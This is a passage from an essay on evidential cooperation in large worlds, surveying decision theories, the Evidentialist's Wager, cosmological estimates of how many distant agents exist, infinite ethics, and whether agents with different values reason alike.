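Oesterheld's first reply is that the correlations arise differently. A gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. In ECL, two agents choose alike because they reason alike, much as two children get the same answer to the same sum, and nothing in their past need have caused both choices. Under several decision theories, including a version of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, this difference matters, and one should both chew the gum and cooperate with similar reasoners.

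The other reply is that even an evidentialist can chew the gum. People in the study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene probably worked by making them want to chew. Someone who has read both studies and chews for their health has a different motive, so their decision is little evidence about their genes. Oesterheld compares this to wet grass, which is normally evidence of rain, but not if you know that a sprinkler has just watered the lawn. If the person does feel a craving for gum, the craving is itself evidence that they have the gene, and giving in to it adds no more.

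Philosophers know this as the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire that a person notices before acting. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains it with a similar case, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. Among people who have the gene, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer:

*P*(cancer | gene and smoking) = *P*(cancer | gene and no smoking).

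If the gene leads to smoking only through a craving, then knowing about the craving has the same effect as knowing about the gene. Vassend, who defends CDT, thinks evidentialists who reason this way are in effect imitating causal reasoning. They hold fixed whatever would otherwise produce a misleading correlation, which causalists see as the purpose of causal knowledge.

The tickle defence also creates a difficulty for ECL. If knowing your motives can remove the evidence about your genes, perhaps it can also remove the evidence about distant agents. You might notice that you are leaning towards cooperation, which would already be evidence of what similar reasoners are likely to do, and your act would add nothing. Ellery Eells, and later Simon Huttegger, developed this thought into an argument that a sufficiently self-aware evidentialist will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles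 and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Huttegger's argument succeeds for Newcomb's problem but doesn't reconcile EDT with CDT in general without questionable further assumptions.

A defender of ECL can answer that a craving is there before you start to think, whereas you don't know where your reasoning will lead until you finish. Similar reasoners have that conclusion in common, and you reach it by deciding. This seems right for someone working out for the first time whether to practise ECL, but less convincing for someone who has known for years what they would do.

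### Functional and updateless decision theories

Distant choices can also matter under theories other than EDT. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares propose that an agent should ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave one output or another. They think of a decision procedure as abstract, like a computer program, so it can run in many places. If the same program runs on two planets with the same input, it can't output "help" on one and "don't help" on the other.

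As Isaacs and Levinstein explain, the formula for functional decision theory (FDT) looks just like the one for CDT. The two theories differ in what belongs to *K*, the things the agent must treat as fixed. Under CDT, *K* includes everything that the physical act doesn't cause, while under FDT it includes only what doesn't depend on the output of the agent's procedure. If the art lover uses the same procedure as the man, her choice depends on that output and so is not part of *K* under FDT.

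Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that she uses his procedure, and that otherwise her choice has nothing to do with his. By helping, he gains 5% of 100 units, or 5, in expectation and gives up 1. The net gain of 4 units is the same as in the EDT calculation, but he reaches it without asking what he would learn from his own act.

No decision procedure determines whether a person has the gene in the chewing-gum case or how the coin landed in John's cell, so under FDT one should chew the gum and keep the dollar. This makes FDT attractive to people who accept cooperation between similar reasoners but dislike the idea of acting to receive good news.

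EDT and FDT also disagree about what to do when an agent already knows the fact its choice would otherwise be evidence about. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If you can see the million dollars, your choice gives you no further evidence about whether it is there, so under EDT you should take both boxes. Under FDT you should still take one, because the predictor's decision to put the money there depended on what your decision procedure does when it sees a full box. Isaacs and Levinstein describe an evidentialist who pays the experimenters $1 not to reveal what is in the opaque box, because she knows that she would take both boxes if she saw inside and that the predictor would have foreseen this.

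Under updateless decision theory, an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular situation. Such an agent also takes only one box in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. It can justify evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as part of a good general policy, and may keep to it after learning what other agents have done.

EDT is easier to apply than either alternative. To estimate *P*(*O* | *A*), you could in principle record what happens to similar agents who make the same decision. To apply FDT, you need to know which events depend on your decision procedure, and there is no agreed way to work this out when another agent's procedure is similar but not identical. This is a serious gap for ECL, because the agents you hope to cooperate with are strangers with different histories and values. FDT clearly supports cooperating with an exact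 copy, but it is uncertain how much further that support extends.

### What a causal decision theorist could accept

Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the latest in the series, report that 39% of the 1,071 who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% towards taking one. Another 31% gave some other answer, such as being undecided. A further 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Two-boxing, which is CDT's answer, was much more popular among the survey's 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured it and 21% favoured taking one box.

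These figures don't measure how many philosophers would accept ECL. Some one-boxers may be relying on FDT or another theory, and might not extend the reasoning to distant strangers. The specialists' preference is some evidence for CDT, but about a fifth of them disagree, so it is hard to justify being nearly certain of it.

Even a convinced causal decision theorist should sometimes arrange to cooperate with copies. In another of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a perfectly trustworthy being called Omega tells you one morning that you will play the donation game tomorrow for a thousand times the usual stakes. The other nineteen players will be copies of you that Omega will make tonight. You care only about your own money, and you will get $5,000 if everyone defects and $38,000 if everyone cooperates. Omega leaves you a book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit yourself to any action.

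Today you can still change the person Omega will copy. By tomorrow it will be too late to affect what the copies do, and under CDT each of you would defect. If you hypnotise yourself into cooperating today, you cause all nineteen copies to cooperate as well, and you gain $33,000. A causal decision theorist should therefore read the book. She could also make a more general commitment to act from now on however she would now have committed herself to act.

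This commitment does nothing to make a distant stranger cooperate. Your future self didn't cause an alien who already exists to decide the way she does, so changing yourself can't change how she decides, even if she reasons exactly as you do. A causal decision theorist cares about what caused the resemblance, and in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) the cause is almost never in the agent's own future.

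Oesterheld sees a partial exception in Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, the universe constantly splits into branches that can no longer affect one another in any ordinary way, and near-copies of you live on in a vast number of them. A commitment you make today helps cause what all these successors do, so they can cooperate across branches even under CDT.

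This gives causal decision theorists a weaker form of ECL, which applies only if the many-worlds interpretation is right. It leaves out every alien and every branch that split off before the commitment. The people it includes start with your values, so at first they have little to gain from cooperating. They may have more to gain after thirty years, if some have come to care about different things.

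### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who leans towards CDT may still have a reason to practise ECL, because she might be wrong. MacAskill, Oesterheld and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT requires even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be correct. They say that when the stakes are much higher under one theory than another, it is rational to hedge by doing what is best under that theory. In a large world, an altruist's choice has much higher stakes under EDT.

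They begin with a moral version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor with 99% reliability foresaw that you would take only B, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Let *q* be your probability, before you decide, that B is full. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

| | Take only B | Take both |
|---|---|---|
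| EDT | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 |
| CDT | 10*q* | 10*q* + 1 |

Taking only B is better than taking both boxes by 8.8 lives under EDT and worse by 1 life under CDT. If you have 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, weighting each difference by your credence in the theory gives 0.088 lives in favour of taking only B and 0.99 lives in favour of taking both. This favours taking both, unless the stakes under EDT are more than 11.25 times as high while those under CDT stay the same.

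Other agents can raise the stakes under EDT. If many of them face the same problem and reason as you do, your taking one box is evidence that they save more lives too. Suppose your choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by one percentage point. Each agent then adds 1% of 8.8 lives to the stakes under EDT, so 1,025 such agents raise the stakes by the required factor of 11.25. With any more, you should take one box. The stakes under CDT stay at one life, because you don't cause anyone else's choice.

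MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 a modest number, citing an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. They add that the wager also works on some ways of comparing infinite worlds. They say a person torn between CDT and FDT should reason the same way, so someone who rejects EDT because of John and the red light could still accept a version of the wager.

The same calculation applies to ECL. Let *p* be your credence in EDT, *c* the cost of helping, and *G* the total gain that EDT would lead you to expect from distant agents. Helping is the better bet when

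*p*(*G* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *G* > *c*/*p*.

In the art lover's case, cooperating meant giving up 1 unit, and a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of receiving 100 units was worth 5 units. With a credence of 1% in EDT, the man needs an expected gain of more than 100 units, so he needs more than 20 agents like her. This calculation leaves out what other agents who share his values would give up by making the same decision. The condition is also harder to meet than the one in the medical version, where every correlated agent was saving lives, which is what you wanted. In ECL, agents add to *G* only if they would serve your values when they would otherwise have served their own.

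### Whether to accept the wager

One reason to hedge between decision theories, instead of following the one you find most convincing, is that most people's intuitions seem to change with the stakes, as MacAskill and colleagues point out. Suppose the opaque box contains either a million doses of a cure or nothing, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Hardly anyone would want to risk a million lives for the gum, even if they find CDT more plausible. Now suppose the opaque box contains either a million doses and the gum, or nothing, and the transparent box contains another million doses. Taking both boxes now seems right, since under EDT at most a stick of gum is at stake. Some of them ran an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under EDT than under CDT.

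They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that contains a proof of the correct decision theory and costs $5. With lives at stake, not buying it before choosing would seem reckless. But if you should simply do what the correct theory requires, buying the book wastes $5, because under either theory you would do better to choose at once.

Neither example shows exactly how to hedge. If you are uncertain which decision theory is correct, you should presumably also be uncertain about the rule for handling that uncertainty, and then about the rule for choosing between such rules. One possible rule is to always follow the theory you find most likely, and the wager fails under that rule. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution. They leave open whether people ought to hedge, and defend only the claim that if people ought to, they should generally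 side with EDT.

It is also difficult to compare stakes between theories. The calculation treats a life saved under EDT as worth the same as a life saved under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues justify this by noting that decision theories don't determine what people should value. If your values come from your moral views, you can use the same values in both sums, and only the probabilities will differ.

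One might object that this common scale unfairly favors EDT. Consider total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism. They agree about the stakes in a world with one person. If we use that agreement to put them on a common scale, then giving one unit of welfare to each of *n* people is worth *n* times as much under the total view as under the average view. In a populous world, the total view will then almost always determine what we should do, however little credence we give it. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the scale, and perhaps we should reject the common scale for EDT and CDT for the same reason.

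MacAskill and colleagues reply that correlations can also lower the stakes under EDT. Suppose that box A contains $10,000 for charity, and box B contains either $20,000 or nothing. With a 99% reliable predictor, taking only box B is better by $9,600 under EDT, and taking both is better by $10,000 under CDT. Now add an evil twin who always chooses as you do, but whose boxes hold half as much money, which goes to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Taking only box B is now also evidence that his cause gets more money, so the stakes fall to $4,800 under EDT but remain $10,000 under CDT.

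This shows that the common scale doesn't favour EDT by definition. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because MacAskill and colleagues also expect such cases to be rare. In a large enough world, a person who uses their scale will nearly always do what EDT requires. Someone could instead choose a scale on which each theory's stakes count equally, and then a 1% credence in EDT would almost never change what they should do. Using the same values for both theories is still the more natural choice for a person whose values are fixed and apply to the whole universe, since how bad she thinks distant suffering is shouldn't change when she changes her mind about decision theory.

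The last worry is fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous gain over a guaranteed modest one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that anyone with nonzero credence in EDT may face a wager in favour of ECL. If so, someone almost certain that ECL is a mistake would still have to practise it if the universe were large enough.

Oesterheld rejects a similar complaint about weak correlations. If you draw enough balls from a box, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, you will almost certainly get some blue ones. Similarly, a slight influence on each of a billion agents can make it very likely that some of them help, if their choices are mostly independent. But the wager also involves uncertainty about whether CDT is correct, and having more agents doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If CDT is correct, none of those agents'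 choices gives you a reason to help.

One could also accept some fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that every way of avoiding it has worse implications. For instance, someone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes let a choice depend on remote events that the choice can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

The worry is more serious the lower one's credence in EDT and similar theories. At 10%, the man needs to expect a gain of more than 10 units, if those theories are right, for the 1 unit he gives up. Three art lovers could provide that, and people often take bets at such odds. At one in a billion, he would need more than 200 million art lovers, and he would almost certainly be giving up his own aim for nothing.

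## Establishing that enough similar agents exist

The number of agents like the art lover is partly a question for cosmology. ECL needs a great many reasoners beyond causal reach, some of them with values unlike ours, but it doesn't depend on any particular kind of multiverse. These reasoners could live in distant galaxies, in other "bubbles" or in an earlier age of the universe.

### How large space is

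The least exotic possibility is that ordinary space, with galaxies throughout, extends very far or forever. Nobody can see far enough to check, but cosmologists can measure the curvature of space, which is described by the parameter Ω_K. If space curves like the surface of a sphere (Ω_K < 0), it is closed and therefore finite. If it is flat (Ω_K = 0) or open, meaning curved the opposite way (Ω_K > 0), it can be infinite.

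Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined a large survey of galaxies and quasars with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. They found Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which favors an open universe by about two standard errors and is only weak evidence against flat space. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) points out that data from the Planck satellite alone had earlier suggested a closed universe. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes Planck as the historical outlier and most other measurements as compatible with flat space.

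Even flat space may be finite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a common mistake to think that curvature determines whether space is finite. Flat space can have any of 18 topologies, and in some of them you would return to your starting point if you travelled far enough in a straight line, as a character in some video games leaves the screen on the right and reappears on the left.

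If space were joined up like this on a small enough scale, we would see signs of it. The cosmic microwave background reaches us from a sphere centred on us. If a trip around the universe were shorter than that sphere's diameter, the sphere would overlap with its own image, and the same pattern of hot and cold spots would appear around two circles in the sky. Astronomers have looked for such pairs and found none. According to Copi and colleagues, the shortest loop through our location must be longer than about 98.5% of the diameter, or roughly 90 billion light years. The search doesn't constrain loops that don't pass through us, which could be much shorter in some of these spaces.

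So the universe could still be finite and fairly small. *The Universe Originating from an Empty Planck-Size Torus* (2026) describes a model in which space is now 1.3 × 10²⁷ metres across, or about 137 billion light years. If it is equally long in every direction, its volume is only about six times that of the observable universe. The simplest closed space would have to be much larger. If the true value of Ω_K were −0.0012, three standard errors below the measurement by Adame and colleagues, the radius of curvature would be about 410 billion light years and the volume more than 3,000 times that of the observable universe.

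### If life is rare

We have found no sign of life elsewhere, and perhaps civilisations are extremely rare. We can't infer from our own existence that they are common, because people in any civilisation would find that they exist, however unlikely it was to arise. The table shows how many other civilisations to expect at two rates. The number of galaxies in each space is estimated from Ord's figure of 20 billion in the affectable universe.

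| Space | Galaxies | One civilisation per 10¹² galaxies | One per 10²⁰ galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finite flat model | 2.8 × 10¹² | about 3 | almost certainly none |
| The closed space | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 1,500 | almost certainly none |
| Infinite space | infinitely many | infinitely many | infinitely many |

If space is infinite and conditions are similar throughout, the rarity of civilisations affects only how far apart they are. At one per 10³⁰ galaxies, the nearest would typically be tens of millions of billions of light years away, which wouldn't matter to someone whose concern doesn't fade with distance. In a modest finite universe, however, the argument could fail if civilisations are rare. If there were only three others, slight correlations wouldn't add up to much, and perhaps none of the three would reason as we do.

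Future humans can't easily serve as the distant agents that ECL is about, because they would be in our causal future. They could still be correlated agents for the Evidentialist's Wager, even if there are no aliens. MacAskill and colleagues cite estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10³⁴ life-years if our descendants settle space and 10⁵⁴ if life becomes mostly digital.

### Other kinds of large world

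Many physicists think that the early universe went through inflation, a brief burst of extremely fast expansion. This would make it less likely that the universe is only slightly larger than the part we see. As Copi and colleagues explain, inflation would have had to last just the right length of time to produce a universe that size, because the universe would be far larger if inflation had lasted longer. They add that this apparent coincidence doesn't rule out such a universe.

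In eternal inflation, the burst ends in one region after another but never everywhere at once, and each region where it ends becomes something like a universe of its own. Oesterheld notes that these regions may differ in their particles, physical constants and number of dimensions. Their inhabitants could be stranger than any aliens in our own space. Some may be like the Namuhs, whom we couldn't help because their bodies need different physics.

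Inflation has more support than the multiverse it might produce. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports an online poll of 1,675 members of the American Physical Society and readers of its magazine. In the poll, 50.8% said inflation was the best explanation of certain puzzles about the early universe, while 19.9% thought that a multiverse explains why the physical constants allow life. Anyone could answer the poll, so it may not represent physicists in general. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025), a smaller survey of 85 people at a 2024 conference, found that inflation was the most popular answer but fell short of a majority.

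A universe that is small in space could also hold many civilisations if it has existed long enough. Oesterheld mentions cyclic models, in which the universe repeatedly expands and collapses. Civilisations from earlier cycles would be beyond our causal reach because we can't affect the past. In the larger poll, 7.7% favoured a bouncing or cyclic universe.

Among respondents, 11.0% chose the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and 35.7% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, on which measurement leaves only one outcome. Afshordi and colleagues found that 87 people chose both many worlds and a cosmological multiverse, when only about 36 would have done so if the two answers were unrelated.

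Quantum branches would mainly supply near-copies of us, though branches that split off long ago could contain quite different species. It is also doubtful that each branch should count as a whole extra world. *listening to pascal muggers*, a forum post, gives the example of someone about to eat an ice cream. If every branch counted fully, she should first look at 100 quantum-generated random digits, so that 10¹⁰⁰ versions of her could enjoy the ice cream instead of one. This seems absurd, and one way to avoid it is to divide a fixed total weight among the branches, so that splitting adds none. The relevant quantity for ECL would then be the share of that weight in branches with correlated agents who hold other values.

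The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed an even larger reality, in which every mathematical structure exists as a universe. It would contain every possible agent, but Oesterheld sees a problem with acting on this view, because no action seems better than any other if everything possible happens somewhere whatever we do. He describes views of this kind as controversial and rarely discussed by physicists. ECL doesn't depend on them, since a sufficiently large ordinary space would contain enough similar agents.

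We also don't need to be sure that the universe is large. Oesterheld points out that our choices matter much more if it is, because they are correlated with many more agents' choices. Even if the chance of a large universe is only 50%, an expected-value calculation will therefore mostly reflect that case. An average utilitarian might reason the opposite way, since a single civilisation can change average welfare more in a small universe. Having more agents also doesn't by itself make cooperation worthwhile, because more of them will be like-minded agents who give something up to cooperate.

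### When every total is infinite

An infinite universe would contain all the agents ECL could need, but it makes value hard to add up. *infinities in ethics* gives the example of saving the whales. An infinite universe will contain infinitely many whales whether or not we save ours, so saving them doesn't change the total. Someone who judges actions only by such totals would be indifferent between any two acts with finite effects. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

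Ordinary altruism may avoid this problem. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that on many ways of extending total views to infinite worlds, a person who can affect only a finite part can reason as if nothing else existed. You could then simply compare a world with our whales to one without them.

This doesn't work so easily for ECL. If infinitely many agents reason as you do, then under EDT your choice counts as evidence about what happens in infinitely many places. Bostrom calls this a "class action". Together the agents make an infinite difference, even though each has only a finite causal effect. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that infinite predictable effects create substantial unresolved problems. They discuss improbable physical scenarios, but an evidentialist in an infinite universe could face similar problems in everyday choices.

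A class action can make an infinite difference, but this may not solve the paralysis, because an infinite total can stay the same. Suppose infinitely many agents each save ten lives in one world and one life in another. In standard arithmetic for infinite sets, the number of lives saved is the same in both worlds, because you can pair off every life saved in the first with one saved in the second. Oesterheld is unsure whether class actions make infinite ethics harder or bring a solution closer, but he expects any solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case.

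### Comparing worlds region by region

One proposal is to compare worlds over larger and larger regions centred on yourself. MacAskill and colleagues do this with a rule called Catching Up, which they take from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Under this rule, one world is better than another if it contains more value in every region beyond a certain size. The world in which everyone saves ten lives is then better than the one in which everyone saves one.

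ECL is less straightforward because cooperation brings losses as well as gains. Suppose the man who cares only about suffering lives in a universe made of an endless row of planets, and that all their inhabitants choose as he does. If everyone cooperates, he gains 3 units on each planet of art lovers, because they relieve misery there. He loses 2 units on each planet of people who share his values, because they help the art lovers instead. In the first row below, the two kinds of planet alternate. In the second, each planet of art lovers is followed by two planets of people like him.

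| Nearest planets counted | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain, alternating row | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Net gain, second row | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

In the alternating row, the net gain is always positive and averages half a unit per planet in the long run. In the second row, it is negative from the eleventh planet onwards and averages a loss of a third of a unit per planet. He should therefore cooperate in the first universe but not in the second. Yet both contain infinitely many planets of each kind, so you could turn one row into the other by moving the planets around, without changing anything that happens on them.

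A defender of the rule can say that real planets are already ordered by their distance from us. If space looks much the same everywhere on large scales, the proportion of each kind of agent should settle to the same figure wherever you start counting. This is plausible for a single infinite space, but less so for eternal inflation, where the proportions depend on how one counts the regions and cosmologists haven't agreed on a method. So although ECL can draw its agents from any kind of large world, the kind of world may matter if there are infinitely many agents.

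### The wager in an infinite universe

MacAskill and colleagues apply the rule to uncertain choices by adopting Frank Arntzenius's version, which compares the expected value of each act in ever larger regions. In their medical version of Newcomb's problem, the threshold for taking one box was 1,025 correlated agents at a 1% credence in EDT, and it would be about 11 billion at a credence of one in a billion. An infinite universe contains regions with more correlated agents than that, so any credence above zero is enough to favor taking one box.

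This makes the wager stronger, but also more fanatical. In a finite universe, a person could reject the wager by having a low enough credence in EDT, whereas in an infinite one she would have to be certain that EDT is wrong. But the argument no longer depends much on how we compare stakes between the theories. If a life counted a thousand times as much under CDT as under EDT, a larger region would compensate for the difference.

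The argument assumes that in every sufficiently large region, more agents choose as you do than choose the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues say an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, but this doesn't help someone decide what to do if she has no idea which group is larger. They think anyone without a reason to consider herself unusual should expect more agents to choose as she does.

They also acknowledge that the region-by-region rule conflicts with the Pareto principle. Under this principle, if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, the first is at least as good. If everyone is equally well off in both, the worlds are therefore equally good, wherever the people live. But under the region-by-region rule, moving people around can reverse which act is better, as it did with the planets. Bostrom has suggested using hyperreal numbers,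 which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that the total is larger if each agent saves ten lives than if each saves one. This would also support the wager, though Arntzenius has raised difficulties for it.

One could instead keep Pareto and give up the rule. But Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that Pareto, together with some other very plausible assumptions, implies that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

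A critic can accept the incomparability. Infinite ethics is a bigger problem for ECL than for some other ways of helping, although defenders of ECL often reply that everyone faces it. If you relieve one person's pain and nobody else is affected, Pareto is enough to show that you made the world better. Pareto could also favour taking one box in the medical case, if every correlated agent saves more people and nobody is worse off. But it can't settle whether to practise ECL, because cooperation makes things better in infinitely many places and worse in infinitely many others. Someone who rejects every way of weighing those gains against those losses would have no reason to cooperate, even if she accepted EDT.

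These difficulties don't arise if the universe is finite but enormous. A universe with 10¹⁰⁰ galaxies would contain about 10⁷⁰ civilisations even if there were only one per 10³⁰ galaxies, and ordinary addition would still work.

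## Estimating whether agents with other values choose as you do

Even in a universe with 10⁷⁰ civilisations, a cooperator gains nothing from acausal cooperation if the only agents who choose as he does also share his values. A cooperator who cares only about suffering needs his decision to be evidence about the decision of, say, an art lover, whose help is worth having because her values differ from his. People who accept the rest of the case for ECL still disagree about how strong that evidence is.

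### Similar reasoning, different aims

Oesterheld argues that what an agent wants and how it decides can vary independently, because a decision theory is a method for pursuing aims, whatever those aims are. He illustrates this with a donation game in which twenty sadists receive, instead of money, hours in which to torture someone. If their choices are correlated strongly enough, each sadist can expect more hours by cooperating, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating. Morally, they ought to defect, because that would mean less torture, but their aims don't prevent them from applying EDT competently.

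Some moral realists would object that there are moral facts, which any rational agent who investigates will eventually accept. Agents who reason well about decisions might then all end up with the same values and have nothing to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld replies that agents can reach superrationality through several decision theories, so they don't all have to find the correct one. He also sees no sign of convergence among people. Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that decision theory should take account of more than causal effects, yet their values differ a great deal. Two humans are a tiny sample, but they show that people can agree about decision theory without sharing values.

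This shows that correlated agents with other values are possible, but not how common they are. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision procedures may be linked to some extent in practice, but he thinks the link is very unlikely to be strong enough to make ECL much less important. As one possible link, *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* mentions that an agent's values may depend on its cognitive architecture (how its mind is built).

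Nguyen and Aldred suggest in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that distant strangers may reason as we do because reasoning tends to converge. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, good reasoners should approach it. If there isn't, successful agents should still resemble one another, because they will have kept whatever methods work. Some of these agents will conclude that one should cooperate with a near copy, and a fraction of those will discover something like ECL. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that others contest this.

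A general similarity in reasoning is also not quite enough, because an act is evidence only about agents who might do the corresponding act for the same reason. In Oesterheld's example, Anna injures her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor. If Bob later injures his left arm, you would expect a doctor to visit him, and you would expect him to bandage his left arm rather than copy Anna by bandaging his right. Similarly, someone who cooperates because of an argument for superrationality learns nothing about agents who have never heard the argument or who have rejected it. If the other nineteen players in the donation game mock superrationality at every opportunity, cooperating with them is pointless.

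### Why like-minded agents may be better matches

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, an agent's choice to cooperate is mostly evidence that like-minded agents are giving something up, and much weaker evidence that agents with other values are helping in return. DiGiovanni concludes that ECL may give humans and early AI systems no reason to change what they do, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. In a later comment, DiGiovanni wrote that the critique "basically holds up" but that other questions matter more.

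Jim Buhler made a similar argument in 2023, though he considers DiGiovanni's essay a better version of it. He accepts that people should practise ECL in theory but doubts that it should change their priorities. In his example, Alice wants to devote her career to preventing suffering on a vast scale. She learns about ECL and wonders whether to work instead for a compromise between her values and those of her analogues, the agents whose decisions are evidence about each other's.

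According to Buhler, two agents are analogues only if they accept compatible decision theories, process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions are connected, and have met similar enough evidence. He thinks this is rarer than we assume. For example, Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who tells her about it, so two versions of her on different days might not be analogues, even though they have nearly everything in common.

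Buhler draws an analogy with biology. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually share an ancestor, and unrelated species evolve such a close resemblance much more rarely. Likewise, an agent who meets all the conditions for being Alice's analogue probably has a similar origin, and so roughly shares her values. There may be exceptions, so suppose Alix is an analogue with different values. Alix must have arrived at her way of thinking by one of a few narrow routes, and there is no reason to expect the values of agents who took those routes to be typical of cooperators in general. Alice would need extremely accurate simulations to find out what they want. Buhler thinks that without them she is more likely to sacrifice her own aims for nothing than to gain from cooperating.

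Buhler says he stated these views more strongly than he held them and may no longer hold them. For simplicity, his argument also treats two decisions as either connected or unconnected. If correlation comes in degrees, a change of mood weakens it without destroying it. And if a bad lunch can disconnect Alice's decision from the one she makes on another day, it also lowers her correlation with both like-minded agents and strangers. Finnveden points out in *Asymmetric ECL* that in a large world, an agent's influence over one group relative to another is mainly what matters. A disturbance that halves every correlation leaves that ratio unchanged.

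The comparison with common descent is harder to answer because it gives a reason to expect the two groups to differ. Finnveden also expects agents to have more influence over those who resemble them. He mentions a possible exception. A human evidentialist who believes that very few other humans accept EDT, but that many AI systems do, might have more influence over the average AI than over the average human. He adds that the AI systems would then have correspondingly little influence over humans, so the exception wouldn't make cooperation easier overall.

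An invented example shows how much can depend on an agent's reasons. Suppose 30% of agents decide whether to practise ECL using a general argument, and all of them reach the same answer. Another 30% use an argument specific to their values, and those with the same values reach the same answer. The rest decide by chance. Before anyone has worked through the arguments, each argument is as likely to favour cooperating as not. The table shows how much your cooperating should raise your probability that another agent cooperates.

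| What you know about your own decision | Agent with your values | Agent with other values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about what will settle it | 18 points | 9 points |
| The general argument will settle it | 30 points | 30 points |
| The argument specific to your values will settle it | 30 points | 0 points |

The 9 points are the 30% chance that the general argument settles your decision multiplied by the 30% chance that it settles the other agent's. The specific argument adds another 9 points for an agent with your values. You learn as much about agents with other values as about those who share yours if you know you are relying on the general argument, but nothing about agents with other values if you know you are relying on the specific one.

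Even if Oesterheld is right that any values can go with any decision procedure, the critics could still be right about the correlations, depending on what moves people when they decide. The man and the art lover could both think "help others when they gain far more than you lose." But he must also decide whether he can bear to leave some suffering in place, while she must decide whether a kinder world would be duller. He shares his worry with agents who have his values, but not with agents who have hers. Real decisions probably involve both shared and value-specific considerations, in which case one should expect a weaker but nonzero correlation with agents who have other values. Nobody has a good way to measure how much weaker. Nguyen and Aldred call the ratio "highly contested". Nguyen believes it is high enough for ECL to be worthwhile, but they take no joint position on a plausible range.

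### Committing to the common good

Defenders of ECL can try to make the general argument decisive by having agents think of their choices more abstractly. Nguyen and Aldred imagine three agents who reason in very similar ways but have different options, and none of them can reward the agent who is able to help her. One can clap her hands or do nothing. In those terms, her choice has no counterpart among the others'. But she can also think of it as a choice between giving money and keeping it, which all three face. If she expects the others to see their choices this way too, her giving is evidence that they will give, including the one who can benefit her.

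In a companion piece, *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, Nguyen and Aldred extend this to agents across the universe, whose concrete options have almost nothing in common. They think many kinds of agent would find it natural to commit to doing their best, from then on, for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with in this way. If such a commitment is possible, and if all these agents are in a similar enough position when they consider it, then making it is evidence that others make it, even if what they each do afterwards is completely different. They call this their most important reason for thinking that ECL remains relevant. They also mention unpublished work that concludes the opposite, on the grounds that agents' options differ too much.

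In Finnveden's more exact version, each agent looks for a joint policy that assigns an action to everyone, and follows its own part only if every participant can expect to do better than by simply pursuing its own values. The argument for using this procedure doesn't depend on anyone's particular circumstances, so one agent's decision to use it seems closely analogous to another's. Finnveden doubts whether the analogy holds when the agents differ greatly in ability. A human can only approximate the procedure by guessing, and it is unclear whether an honest guess is evidence that a superintelligence carries out the full calculation.

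This seems to be the best reply to DiGiovanni and Buhler, because it identifies a choice that agents can make before they consult their particular values. Its weak point is the step from a commitment to later acts. Suppose the man commits himself today and finds next year that he can do something very good for art lovers by sacrificing some of his own aims. If he has to think it over again, his decision will depend on his reasoning next year about this particular sacrifice. His choice is then mainly evidence about agents in similar positions, and it may come too late to be much evidence about who made the general commitment.

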